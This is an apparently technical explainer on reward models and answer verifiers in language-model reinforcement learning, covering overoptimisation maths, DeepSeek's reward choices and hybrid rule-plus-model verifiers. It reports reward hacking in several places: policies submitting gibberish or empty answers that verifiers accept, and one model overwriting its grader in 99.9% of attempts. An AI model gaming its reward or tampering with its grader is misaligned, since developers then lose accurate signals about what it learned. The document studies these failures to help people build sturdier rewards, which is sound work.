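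Other common remedies were less effective. Normalising the process scores only delayed the collapse. In tests on artificially padded solutions, both a length penalty and a length adjustment could still favour some kinds of repetition over the correct solution.

Clipping and differencing together removed the harm, but they beat the plain correctness check by only 0.86 points, which could be due to chance on a test of 5,000 problems. The combination also beat the check alone in nearly every comparison on five other Qwen models, so the process scorer probably helped a little.

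### How hard selection and training push

Even a nearly perfect scorer can fail as a reward if training optimizes for its scores strongly enough. Suppose that, for some prompt, 50% of the policy's answers are correct and 49.9% are plainly wrong. The remaining 0.1% are exploits, wrong answers that the scorer overrates. The scorer gives correct answers 0.9, plainly wrong answers 0.1 and exploits 0.99. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, it scores the correct one higher 99.8% of the time, so it would do very well on a benchmark of such comparisons.

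Best-of-8 returns an exploit if at least one of the eight answers is an exploit, and a plainly wrong answer only if all eight are plainly wrong:

P(exploit) = 1 − 0.999^8 = 0.8%

P(plainly wrong) = 0.499^8 = 0.4%

In the other 98.8% of cases, it returns a correct answer. Best-of-1000 almost never returns a plainly wrong answer, but it returns an exploit about 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1000). Best-of-N can make an answer at most N times as probable as it was under the policy, so with eight samples, an exploit that starts at 0.1% can't exceed 0.8%.

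For training, take the KL-penalised objective from the first section, which subtracts β log [π(y) / π₀(y)] from the score r(y) of each answer. The policy that maximises this objective must have the same penalised reward for every answer. If one answer had a higher penalised reward than another, moving a little probability to it would improve the objective. Solving for the probabilities gives:

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

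Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z cancels when we compare exploits with correct answers:

P(exploit) / P(correct) = (0.001 / 0.5) × e^((0.99 − 0.9)/β)

Lowering β makes exploits more common, even though the scorer and its error of 0.09 stay the same. With β at 0.1, the exponential is e^0.9, or about 2.5. Exploits make up 0.5% of answers, and nearly all the rest are correct. With β at 0.01, the exponential is e^9, or about 8,100, and exploits make up 94%. Exploits and correct answers are equally common when β is about 0.0145.

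| Method | Correct | Plainly wrong | Exploits | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 50.0% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Best-of-8 | 98.8% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Training, β = 0.1 | 99.5% | 0.03% | 0.5% | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Best-of-1000 | 36.8% | About 0% | 63.2% | 0.96 | 3.97 |
| Training, β = 0.01 | 5.8% | About 0% | 94.2% | 0.98 | 6.33 |

The average score keeps rising as the answers get worse, so a developer who watched only the score would think training was going well.

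The last column shows how far each method moves the answers from the original policy. For best-of-N, there is a general limit, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) credits to earlier work by Beirami and colleagues and by Mroueh:

KL divergence ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N

Let u be the fraction of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. If there are no ties, best-of-N makes that answer N × u^(N−1) times as probable as it was under the policy. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the answers that best-of-N returns, which is exactly log N − (N − 1)/N. Ties reduce the divergence, so the table shows 0.67 for best-of-8 and 3.97 for best-of-1000, below the limits of 1.20 and 5.91.

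When a scorer picks the best of several samples, divergence grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so each additional unit requires about 2.7 times as many. A divergence of 20 would take more than a billion samples per question. Training can reach that divergence in small steps, because each update starts from the policy the previous update produced.

The same thing happens in a simple model of training without a penalty. In this model, each update multiplies every answer's probability by e^(ηr), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After t updates, the policy is exactly the one in the formula above, with β = 1/(ηt). Training for longer is therefore equivalent to weakening the penalty, and the total probability of exploits approaches 1 as training continues.

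A scorer also rates far more answers during training than when it picks the best of a few for a user. If one in a thousand of the 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had been an exploit that the reward favoured, training would have rewarded exploits more than 5,000 times, even if they had never become more common. At the same rate, a user who asks for the best of eight answers would meet an exploit about once in 125 questions, and it wouldn't affect the model's answer to the next question.

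So the two stages differ only in how strongly they optimize against the scorer. Best-of-8 and training with β at 0.1 move the policy about equally far and give almost equally good answers. Best-of-N with about 2,840 samples would return exploits 94% of the time, the same rate as training with β at 0.01. Using a scorer only at test time therefore doesn't make it safe. In Cobbe and colleagues' experiments, accuracy began to fall beyond about 400 samples, although the policy was never trained against the verifier.

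### The measurements of 2022

Overoptimisation means optimising a score so far that the real objective suffers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton (2022) at OpenAI measured it for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Having people judge every answer would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

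The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the following curves fitted the results well:

Best-of-N: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The number a measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and b measures how strongly overoptimisation counteracts it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25 and takes about 1,400 samples. The score would return to its starting level at a divergence of 25, but that would take about 200 billion samples, so practical limits on N can hide a scorer's weaknesses.

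Leo Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced overoptimisation, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

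Reinforcement learning had to diverge much further from the initial model than best-of-N before the gold score improved, and also before it fell. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. But some of this divergence is unrelated to the reward, so equal divergence doesn't mean the two methods applied equal optimization pressure. At equal proxy scores, their curves looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-N, so training on an imperfect scorer can be the better choice if it stops in time.

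In these experiments, the KL penalty did little except make the policy stop earlier. It didn't improve the gold score at a given divergence, though Leo Gao and colleagues warned that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings. The finding agrees with the simple model above, in which weakening the penalty has the same effect as training longer.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. The policies were versions of GPT-3, all the proxies were discriminative, and the gold model was only a stand-in for people. Leo Gao and colleagues thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a scorer deliberately, and expected that the curves might not hold for policies that could.

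A newer study, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026), used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It found that performance grows roughly in proportion to:

√(min(log M, K))

Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the policy's allowed KL divergence. The law held both for best-of-N and for policy tilting, which reweights the policy's answers according to their scores. Once K is large compared with log M, further optimisation adds nothing, and only more data helps. But log M grows slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises it by only a quarter, so making a scorer safe for much stronger optimisation takes many times more comparisons.

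### Answers the scorer has not seen

In the worked example, the scorer's errors stayed the same and only their frequency changed. Real scorers can also become less accurate during training, because the policy starts writing answers unlike the ones the scorers were trained on.

Leo Gao and colleagues believed this was the main reason the gold score fell. In their example, a scorer is trained only on answers for which longer is better. It learns to prefer length, which works until the policy writes answers longer than any in the training data. Extra length then raises the score without improving the answer. They had seen this happen in other experiments.

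Selection largely avoids the problem because the policy stays fixed. A developer can train a scorer on samples from the same policy whose answers it will rank, as Cobbe and colleagues did. In training, even a scorer that matches the policy at first may stop matching it as the policy changes, as happened with Peiyi Wang and colleagues' process scorer. Liu and colleagues conclude that many reward models, especially discriminative ones, are still unreliable when the subject, difficulty or reasoning format changes.

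Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much the source of the training answers matters. They used a large reward model as the ground truth to label all the preferences. They then trained five smaller reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs written by the policy (Pythia, with 2.8 billion parameters) and pairs from UltraFeedback, written by other models. They also made a compressed version of the ground truth, which ranked all answers correctly but gave them very similar scores. The table shows three of the five trained models, the ground truth and the compressed version. Reward variance measures how widely the scores of the policy's answers to a prompt spread around their average, after all rewards are adjusted to the same overall scale.

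| Reward | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained on half of each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained on UltraFeedback answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Ground truth | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |
| Compressed ground truth | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

Of the trained models, the one trained only on UltraFeedback was the most accurate on UltraFeedback answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. In these experiments, reward models with this pattern of accuracy worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking, so choosing a reward model by its accuracy on other models' answers would have meant choosing the wrong one.

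One remedy is to retrain the scorer on fresh answers as the policy changes. Leo Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve for reinforcement learning. If a developer covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new scorer for each, the final gold score rises by:

b × d × log k

By this formula, going from one scorer to four helps as much as going from four to sixteen. The researchers didn't test this estimate, which assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

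### Differences between scores

The compressed ground truth in the table ranks every pair of answers correctly, so no scorer could do better at best-of-N, where only the order matters. But as a training reward, it did worse than several of the far less accurate models.

A scorer that picks good answers can fail as a training reward because the policy learns from the size of the differences between rewards. Suppose one scorer gives three answers to a prompt 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.52, 0.50 and 0.48. Both rank the answers in the same order. After subtracting the average, the first scorer's rewards are +0.4, 0 and −0.4, and the second's are +0.02, 0 and −0.02, so the second scorer produces updates a twentieth of the size.

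Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the training time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3, so shrinking every difference in reward between answers to a tenth divides the variance by 100 and makes the bound about 4.6 times higher. This holds however accurate the reward model is, and the result also applies to the time needed to improve the answers' true quality.

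In the experiment with Pythia, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one epoch, whereas accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of −0.28. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, at 0.94. The negative correlation shows that accuracy alone can be misleading. It doesn't show that accuracy does harm, because these figures come from only seven rewards, including one that the researchers designed to be accurate but unhelpful.

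In the first two epochs, the policy improved faster with a trained reward model than with the ground truth, whose scores for the policy's answers varied less. The advantage was temporary because, with longer training, the true quality of the answers levelled off sooner under the trained models and could fall because of reward hacking. A less accurate reward whose scores vary more may therefore suit a short training run, but accuracy matters more in a long one.

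Large differences between scores don't help if they don't reflect the quality of the answers. Razin and colleagues also tested four published reward models on several policies. One of them, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest score variance on every policy, and training with it produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and was not the best one to train with. The best reward model also varied from policy to policy, which a single ranking can't show, because a scorer may separate one policy's answers well and another's hardly at all.

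The training algorithm also matters. The main experiments used RLOO, which compares each reward with the average reward of the other samples. The original GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so the two sets of scores in the three-answer example would give identical advantages. This division protects against scores that are too close together, but it also magnifies differences that don't matter.

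The scorer in the worked example rates the exploit only 0.09 higher than a correct answer, but that gap can lead training to discourage correct answers. In a group of 16 answers with eight correct, seven plainly wrong and one exploit, each correct answer gets an advantage of +0.86 and the exploit gets +1.08, so training encourages both. Later, when the policy has stopped writing plainly wrong answers, a group might contain 15 correct answers and one exploit. The 0.09 gap is then the only difference between scores in the group, so the exploit's advantage rises to +3.87 and each correct answer's falls to −0.26.

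*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the same group, the exploit would get an advantage of only +0.084 and the correct answers −0.006. Training would still push the model towards the exploit, but much more weakly.

### DeepSeek's rewards for reasoning

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek chose rule-based rewards for its reasoning models wherever rules could check an answer, because rules were hard to manipulate. It also trained its learned reward model on examples that included the reasoning behind each judgement, to reduce the risk of reward hacking.

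*DeepSeek-R1* did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks, either to judge outcomes or to judge steps. DeepSeek ruled them out because it had observed that they were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them would take a lot of compute and complicate training.

Both reasons concern long training runs, and DeepSeek still used learned judges where the model had less opportunity to exploit them. To build a set of about 600,000 reasoning examples for supervised training, it sampled several answers per prompt and kept the correct ones. For some of these prompts, DeepSeek-V3 judged correctness by comparing the answers with the reference. In the final stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek used the preference-based reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that using the reward for longer could lead to reward hacking.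 It named writing as a task where a reliable reward was hard to build.

DeepSeek changed its position on reasoning tasks in November 2025. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write mathematical proofs, using a reasoning verifier as the reward. A proof has no final answer for a program to compare, so the rule-based check could not be used. As the policy improved, the team used its new proofs to train a better verifier, which was the retraining DeepSeek had earlier wanted to avoid. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced the human labellers.

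*DeepSeek-V3.2*, released a month later, still used rule-based rewards for its main reasoning and agent tasks. An experimental variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, added the data and reward method from the work on proofs. DeepSeek also found that weakening or removing the KL penalty could improve results in subjects such as mathematics. This may be because the reward in those subjects has few errors to exploit, so the penalty holds back more useful changes than harmful ones.

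For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek replaced conventional scalar reward models with a generative reward model on tasks that are hard to verify. The generative model judges answers against written criteria, while rules and tests still cover tasks that are easy to check. The policy itself acts as the judge, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles at once. The verifier therefore changes along with the policy, which addresses drift, but a policy that judges its own answers may make the same mistakes when judging as it did when answering.

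## What should grade answers in training when the correct answer is known?

When a training problem has a reference answer, the simplest grader is a program that compares the policy's answer with it. The program takes very little compute and rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects many correct answers whose notation or wording differs from the reference. A language model given the reference can accept more of these correct answers, but it is a learned judge, so the policy may learn to exploit its errors.

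### Extract, parse and compare

A rule-based verifier for maths first extracts the final answer, usually by looking for a box or a phrase such as "the answer is". It parses this text into a number or an algebraic expression, then compares the result with the reference. It can compare them as text, as numbers within a small tolerance, or as expressions that algebra can show to be equal.

A correct answer can fail at any of these steps. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a probability problem whose reference answer is 448/15625. The rules rejected the policy's answer of 0.028672, which is exactly the same number. On 500 MATH problems, the rules wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. A language model used as the verifier wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, so replacing rules with a model does not guarantee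 better grading.

How often rule-based checkers fail depends heavily on the program. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same program, Math-Verify, disagreed on 49.9% of them. With Math-Verify's default settings, whitespace and punctuation, rather than difficult mathematics, caused 93% of the failures. Models being trained don't produce these variants at the same rates, so the figures show where the checkers are fragile but not how often they fail in training.

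Rules can also accept wrong answers. One of Xin's checkers treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%. It therefore accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, but none of them when the reference was smaller.

### Tests and formal proofs

For code, the verifier runs the policy's program on a set of tests. Tests tend to err in the opposite direction from answer matching, because a wrong program may pass every test the developer thought to include. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors. In one, adding 80 times as many tests to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, lowered models' measured success rates by as much as 19% to 29%. In another, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, an automated search found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

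Weak tests don't always harm training. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but left accuracy on new problems almost unchanged. Training fails much more badly when the policy can overwrite the program that grades it. One small model ended up overwriting its grader in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems.

In Lean, a language for machine-checkable mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. If the kernel accepts a proof, the proof establishes the formal statement. But someone first has to translate the original problem into that statement, and a bad translation can be trivial or impossible to prove. An audit of five Lean benchmarks found 4,833 possible defects, including both kinds. A proof checker is therefore a reliable source of reward only when the formal statements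 match the original problems.

### How many correct answers the rules reject

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the errors of answer-matching programs on model outputs and then trained policies with different verifiers. They took 1,000 problems from each of four maths training sets, collected answers from several Qwen and DeepSeek models, and had GPT-4o label whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked 1,000 of the labels and agreed with nearly all of them.

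At least 99% of the answers each checker accepted were correct. The table shows each checker's recall, the percentage of correct answers it accepted, for answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last column comes from a separate test on science and other non-maths questions.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Maths average | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
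| Verl | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 86 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 92 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 93 | 47 |

The 86% average recall that Huang and colleagues report is accurate only for the Verl checker, which mostly matches strings. The two checkers that can interpret mathematical notation reject about half as many correct answers. All three do badly outside maths.

Recall also fell as the policies became stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the stronger models can solve, because the rules often grade answers to those problems incorrectly. A checker that works well early in training may therefore reject more correct answers later.

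In GRPO, wrongly rejecting a correct solution can train the policy to avoid it. Suppose three of five solutions to the kennel problem are right, but one of them ends in "147 kg" and the checker accepts only "147". The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The two accepted solutions get an advantage of +1.22, while the third gets −0.82 because of its format, the same as the two wrong ones. If the checker rejects every correct solution to a problem, the policy learns nothing from that problem.

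There is a simple way to estimate the cost when errors are random. If a verifier wrongly rejects a fraction FN of correct answers and wrongly accepts a fraction FP of incorrect ones, a correct answer earns 1 − FN on average and an incorrect one earns FP. The difference between them is:

J = 1 − FN − FP

The learning signal is proportional to J. Rules that reject 14% of correct answers and accept no wrong ones have a J of 0.86, and so does a model that rejects 4% and accepts 10%. Despite the equal J, the studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed suggest that wrong acceptances are worse than wrong rejections. In code experiments with J fixed at 0.3, policies scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors. Those errors were random, so the policy couldn't learn to cause them. When it can, J is of very little use for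 predicting the result of training.

### Asking a model only after the rules reject

Huang and colleagues' remedy was a hybrid verifier. Math-Verify grades each answer first, and any answer it accepts gets the reward. If it rejects an answer, a language model compares the answer with the reference and makes the final decision. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the language model, a small reasoning model with no training as a verifier.

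On the DeepScaleR problems, Math-Verify accepted 93.5% of correct answers. The small model accepted half of the rest, which brought the hybrid's recall to 96.8%. Adding the small model lowered precision, the percentage of accepted answers that were correct, from 99.5% to 98.6%. On its own, the small model would have accepted only 77.4% of correct answers, partly because small models can overthink easy comparisons.

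They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR. Its average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0% with the rules alone and to 57.3% with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time. The 2.3-point difference is between the best checkpoints of two runs, so some of it may be due to chance.

Other results also favour combining rules with a model. *TinyV* (2025) adds a small language model to correct the rules' wrong rejections, which it attributes mainly to natural language in the answer or the reference. According to Gupta and Joshi, this addition improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and lengthened each training step by only 6%. Huang and colleagues trained on science and other subjects, where Math-Verify recognised fewer than half of the correct answers. A hybrid verifier raised accuracy on difficult science questions from 41.4% to 45.0%.

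The hybrid reduces wrong rejections but adds no protection against wrong acceptances, because the language model can still accept nonsense that the rules correctly rejected.

### A more accurate verifier, a worse reward

Next, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the small reasoning model to verify. They had it judge answers to 1,000 problems, kept the judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's, and trained it on about 20,000 of them. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the model's recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%.

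During training, GPT-4o regularly regraded the policy's answers to 1,000 problems to give an "oracle reward". For about 450 iterations, this stayed close to the training reward, which came from the hybrid with the fine-tuned model. Then the training reward jumped and the oracle reward fell steeply. The policy had started answering with a lone symbol or a long run of gibberish, and the verifier accepted these answers.

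The best checkpoint from this run scored 55.6%, barely above the 55.0% with rules alone. The same verifier failed on two other training sets. On Skywork-OR1, the rewards diverged after 400 steps and the policy reached 55.5%, against 58.7% with rules. On the science and other non-maths questions, the rewards diverged after about 200 steps, and the policy's accuracy on difficult science questions ended at 35.9%, down from 36.4% before training.

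A test on a fixed set of answers could not have predicted this, because those answers were genuine attempts to solve the problems. The verifier graded 8,192 answers per iteration, or about 3.7 million by the time the policy's exploit took over. Huang and colleagues used no KL penalty to restrain the policy.

Hard problems make it easy for a policy to start learning exploits. Suppose the policy samples eight answers to a problem it can't solve, and the verifier happens to accept one nonsense answer. That answer gets an advantage of +2.65, and the seven genuine but wrong attempts get −0.38 each. The exploit only needs to work more often than genuine attempts do on the hardest problems, even if it fails on most others. This fits a finding in Gupta and Joshi's review that policies tamper with their graders most readily when legitimate rewards are scarce.

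### Is reasoning what makes a verifier exploitable?

Huang and colleagues also tested verifiers directly. On 471 problems, they gave each verifier 13 kinds of worthless answer, including gibberish and bare assertions that the answer was correct. The table shows how often selected verifiers accepted these answers, averaged over the 13 kinds, and what happened when the researchers used them in training.

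| Verifier | Reasons first? | Trained to verify? | Worthless answers accepted | Exploited in training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | No | 12.3% | No |
| The same model after fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | 18.8% | Yes, on three training sets |
| General-Verifier, 1.5B | Yes | Yes | 7.7% | None reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Yes | No | 1.6% | Not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Yes | No | 1.2% | Not tested |
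| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | Yes | No | 12.0% | Not tested |
| xVerify, 0.5B | No | Yes | 0.1% | Not tested |
| xVerify, 3B | No | Yes | 0.4% | No |

The two versions of xVerify, which give a verdict without reasoning, accepted almost none of the worthless answers. Huang and colleagues then trained a policy with the 3-billion-parameter version in the hybrid. Over 550 steps, the training reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle reward. The policy's final accuracy on AIME 2024 was 21.7%, compared with 20.4% for the policy trained with the hybrid that used the untrained reasoning model. The difference is less than half a problem, so the result shows that xVerify was safe in this run but is little evidence that it trained a better policy.

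Based on these results, Huang and colleagues advise developers to prefer discriminative verifiers in training. They argue that misleading text has more opportunity to affect the verdict when a verifier writes out its reasoning, and that training on correct-or-incorrect labels alone encourages a verifier to ignore irrelevant features of an answer.

However, xVerify is a generative verifier, and is discriminative only in the sense that it doesn't reason before its verdict. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *xVerify*, fine-tuned ordinary language models to write "Correct" or "Incorrect" after reading the question, the response and the reference answer. The 3-billion-parameter version that Huang and colleagues used started as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the paper describes no scalar head. The experiments by Huang and colleagues therefore compare reasoning with no reasoning, and don't test a verifier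 with a scalar head. The probability of a direct verdict is mathematically close to a scalar score, so the advice may hold for scalar heads too, but that needs a separate test.

The experiments also don't show that reasoning was the cause. The policy exploited the fine-tuned reasoning model but not xVerify, and the two verifiers differ in several other ways. xVerify has twice as many parameters and belongs to a different model family. It was also trained on much more varied data, about 43,000 responses from 15 models, with labels from GPT-4o and, for the harder cases, from people. Annotators had instructions to mark a response as incorrect if it never settled on an answer, or if it was irrelevant and contained the right answer only by coincidence. The fine-tuned reasoning model was trained on its own judgements of one strong model's answers, and those answers probably included very little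 nonsense.

Other evidence suggests that training data matters. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a judge trained on truncated responses labelled incorrect accepted only 0.1% of worthless answers, although nobody tested it in reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning evidently doesn't have to make a reasoning verifier unreliable. General-Verifier, a fine-tuned model that reasons before its verdict, was less vulnerable than the other small reasoning models that specialise in maths or long reasoning. On Skywork-OR1, it helped train a policy to 60.6%, against 58.7% with rules, and Huang and colleagues report no exploitation there.

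A judge that gives short verdicts can also be unsafe to train against. In another study in the review, a policy trained against a judge that gave binary verdicts collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on MATH, mostly by submitting empty answers.

The evidence for direct verdicts in training comes from one xVerify run on one training set and the tests with worthless answers. The evidence against reasoning comes mainly from a single fine-tuned model. A fairer experiment would train the same base model on the same labelled answers, once with reasoning and once without, and repeat the reinforcement learning several times with each verifier. Until someone does this, a direct verdict seems a sensible first choice when there is a reference answer, partly because it takes much less compute. Developers should still regrade samples of the policy's answers with a different judge throughout training.

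### Why a reference makes judging easier

A verifier that is given the reference answer mainly has to check whether two answers mean the same thing, which is usually easier than solving the problem. If the reference for the kennel problem is 147 kilograms and the policy answers 0.147 tonnes, the verifier needs to convert the units but doesn't need to work out the answer itself.

A model can compare answers with a reference even when it usually can't solve the questions itself. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answered only 22.6% of the university exam questions correctly. Yet when it had the reference answers, its judgements of other models' responses agreed almost perfectly with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.88 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Some of that agreement may come from errors the two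 models share.

This also explains why reasoning helps less here than it does when a verifier has no reference answer. On Chen and colleagues' main test set, GPT-4o was 96.4% accurate when it gave a verdict directly and 97.0% accurate when it reasoned first, but reasoning raised the cost of grading the set from $13.09 to $20.15. On question sets kept out of xVerify's training, reasoning slightly lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, from 96.2% to 95.9%. The smallest xVerify, with half a billion parameters, was 96.9% accurate on the main test set and 95.5% accurate on the held-out sets.

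The time difference is larger when the verifier writes at length. To grade 200 answers, the 7-billion-parameter xVerify took 67 seconds on average, while Prometheus, a judge of the same size that writes detailed feedback before its score, took 881.

Some comparisons require reasoning. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, the reference is the number of ways to choose 4 items from n, and the policy gives the equivalent formula n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24. A verifier may need to expand the formula to see that the two match. Su and colleagues cite Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, as a case where reasoning helped a reward model that saw the reference. They also note that such reward models had needed about 800,000 training examples for maths alone. How much reasoning a verifier needs probably depends on how far correct answers can differ in form from the reference.

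No verifier can make up for a wrong reference answer. Gupta and Joshi found that the only remedy that had worked was rechecking the reference answers.

### Rewards beyond maths

A verifier that reads the reference answer is useful mainly because it can grade answers that rules can't. Su and colleagues report that only 60.3% of their maths problems, and 45.4% of questions from many subjects, had a single numerical answer that rules could check.

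For *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected about 230,000 questions with short reference answers in subjects such as physics, chemistry and finance. They also trained General-Verifier, the 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that Huang and colleagues later tested. In one of their examples, the reference answer for the work done in pushing a box is 4.9 J and the policy's answer is 4.9 N·m. A joule is a newton-metre, so the policy's answer is correct, but the rules rejected it while General-Verifier accepted it.

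Ma and colleagues' reward also depended on length. An accepted answer earned 1, minus 0.05 for each unit by which its length differed from the reference's, with the penalty capped at 0.5. They introduced the penalty to discourage excessive length, but it may also have made the policy less likely to produce long, empty answers.

Training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from 51.6% to 62.8% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and from 26.3% to 42.9% on GPQA. The wider range of questions and the verifier both contributed, but these figures don't show how much each added.

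Su and colleagues compared rules with a model more directly. Their verifier, RM-7B, gives a direct verdict, and the reward can be either the verdict or the probability the verifier assigns to it. To collect its training data, they ran reinforcement learning on 40,000 questions with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, and kept all 160,000 of the policy's answers with the judge's verdicts. RM-7B therefore learned from the kind of answers a policy writes during training, including badly formatted ones.

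The table shows the policy's accuracy, in percent, after training on different numbers of questions.

| Training questions | Rules, maths | RM-7B, maths | Rules, many subjects | RM-7B, many subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 63.4 | 26.2 | 30.8 |
| 60,000 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 20.1 | 33.3 |
| 100,000 | 51.7 | 65.0 | 16.9 | 35.0 |

When RM-7B graded the answers, more data generally improved the policy, but when rules graded them, the policy eventually got worse. The rules were crude, though, because they checked only whether the response contained the reference text, and the references in the maths test set averaged between 34 and 54 words. A program like Math-Verify, with short references, would have been a stronger baseline.

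Su and colleagues also graded the final tests with the 72-billion-parameter model they had used to train RM-7B. If the policy learned to exploit an error that both verifiers share, its test score would also rise. The high agreement with GPT-4o makes this less of a concern, but an unrelated judge would have been safer for the final tests.

Using the verifier's probability as the reward instead of its yes-or-no verdict made almost no difference in maths, where the verifier was probably nearly certain of most verdicts. On the multi-subject questions, it raised accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with one training algorithm and from 28.1% to 30.0% with another, but made no difference with a third. A probability can give partial credit when it is unclear whether two answers match.

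A known answer can also provide a reward without any verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) introduced VeriFree, which has the policy write its reasoning and then uses the probability that the policy would write the reference answer next as the reward. If that probability is 0.3, the reward is 0.3. Sampling an answer and checking for an exact match would give a reward of 1 in 30% of cases and 0 otherwise, so the average is the same. VeriFree matched or beat training with a model as the verifier on several benchmarks, and it needs no memory for a separate verifier. The policy can't exploit a verifier's mistakes, but, as with exact matching, it gets little reward if it would write "147 kg" when the reference is "147".

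## Can a generative judge supply the reward when there is no answer key?

A request for a short story or medical advice has no reference answer, so the judge has to assess each response without one, as it would at test time. Its mistakes then become part of the reward that the policy is trained to maximize. Another practical difficulty is that GRPO needs a number for each response, while a generative judge writes text such as "Response A is better".

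### From a written judgement to a number

The reward can be the probability of the judge's verdict, as in GenRM, which uses the probability of the token "Yes". A pairwise judge also needs an answer to compare each sampled answer with. *RRC* describes a version in which the policy writes one extra answer by always taking the most probable token, and each sampled answer's reward is the probability that the judge prefers it to this extra answer. For a judge that grades from 0 to 9, the reward can be the average grade, weighted by probability. If the judge gives 50% probability to a 6, 30% to a 7 and 20% to an 8, the reward is 6.7.

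These probabilities provide little information for training the policy if the judge reasons first, because the reasoning usually determines the verdict before the judge writes it. A good answer and a slightly better one might both get 0.98. For one reasoning judge in *RRC*, 42.3% of the probabilities were below 0.1, 46.0% above 0.9, and 11.7% in between.

Another option is a rubric, a list of criteria written for the particular prompt, each with a weight. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a program adds up the results. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use this formula:

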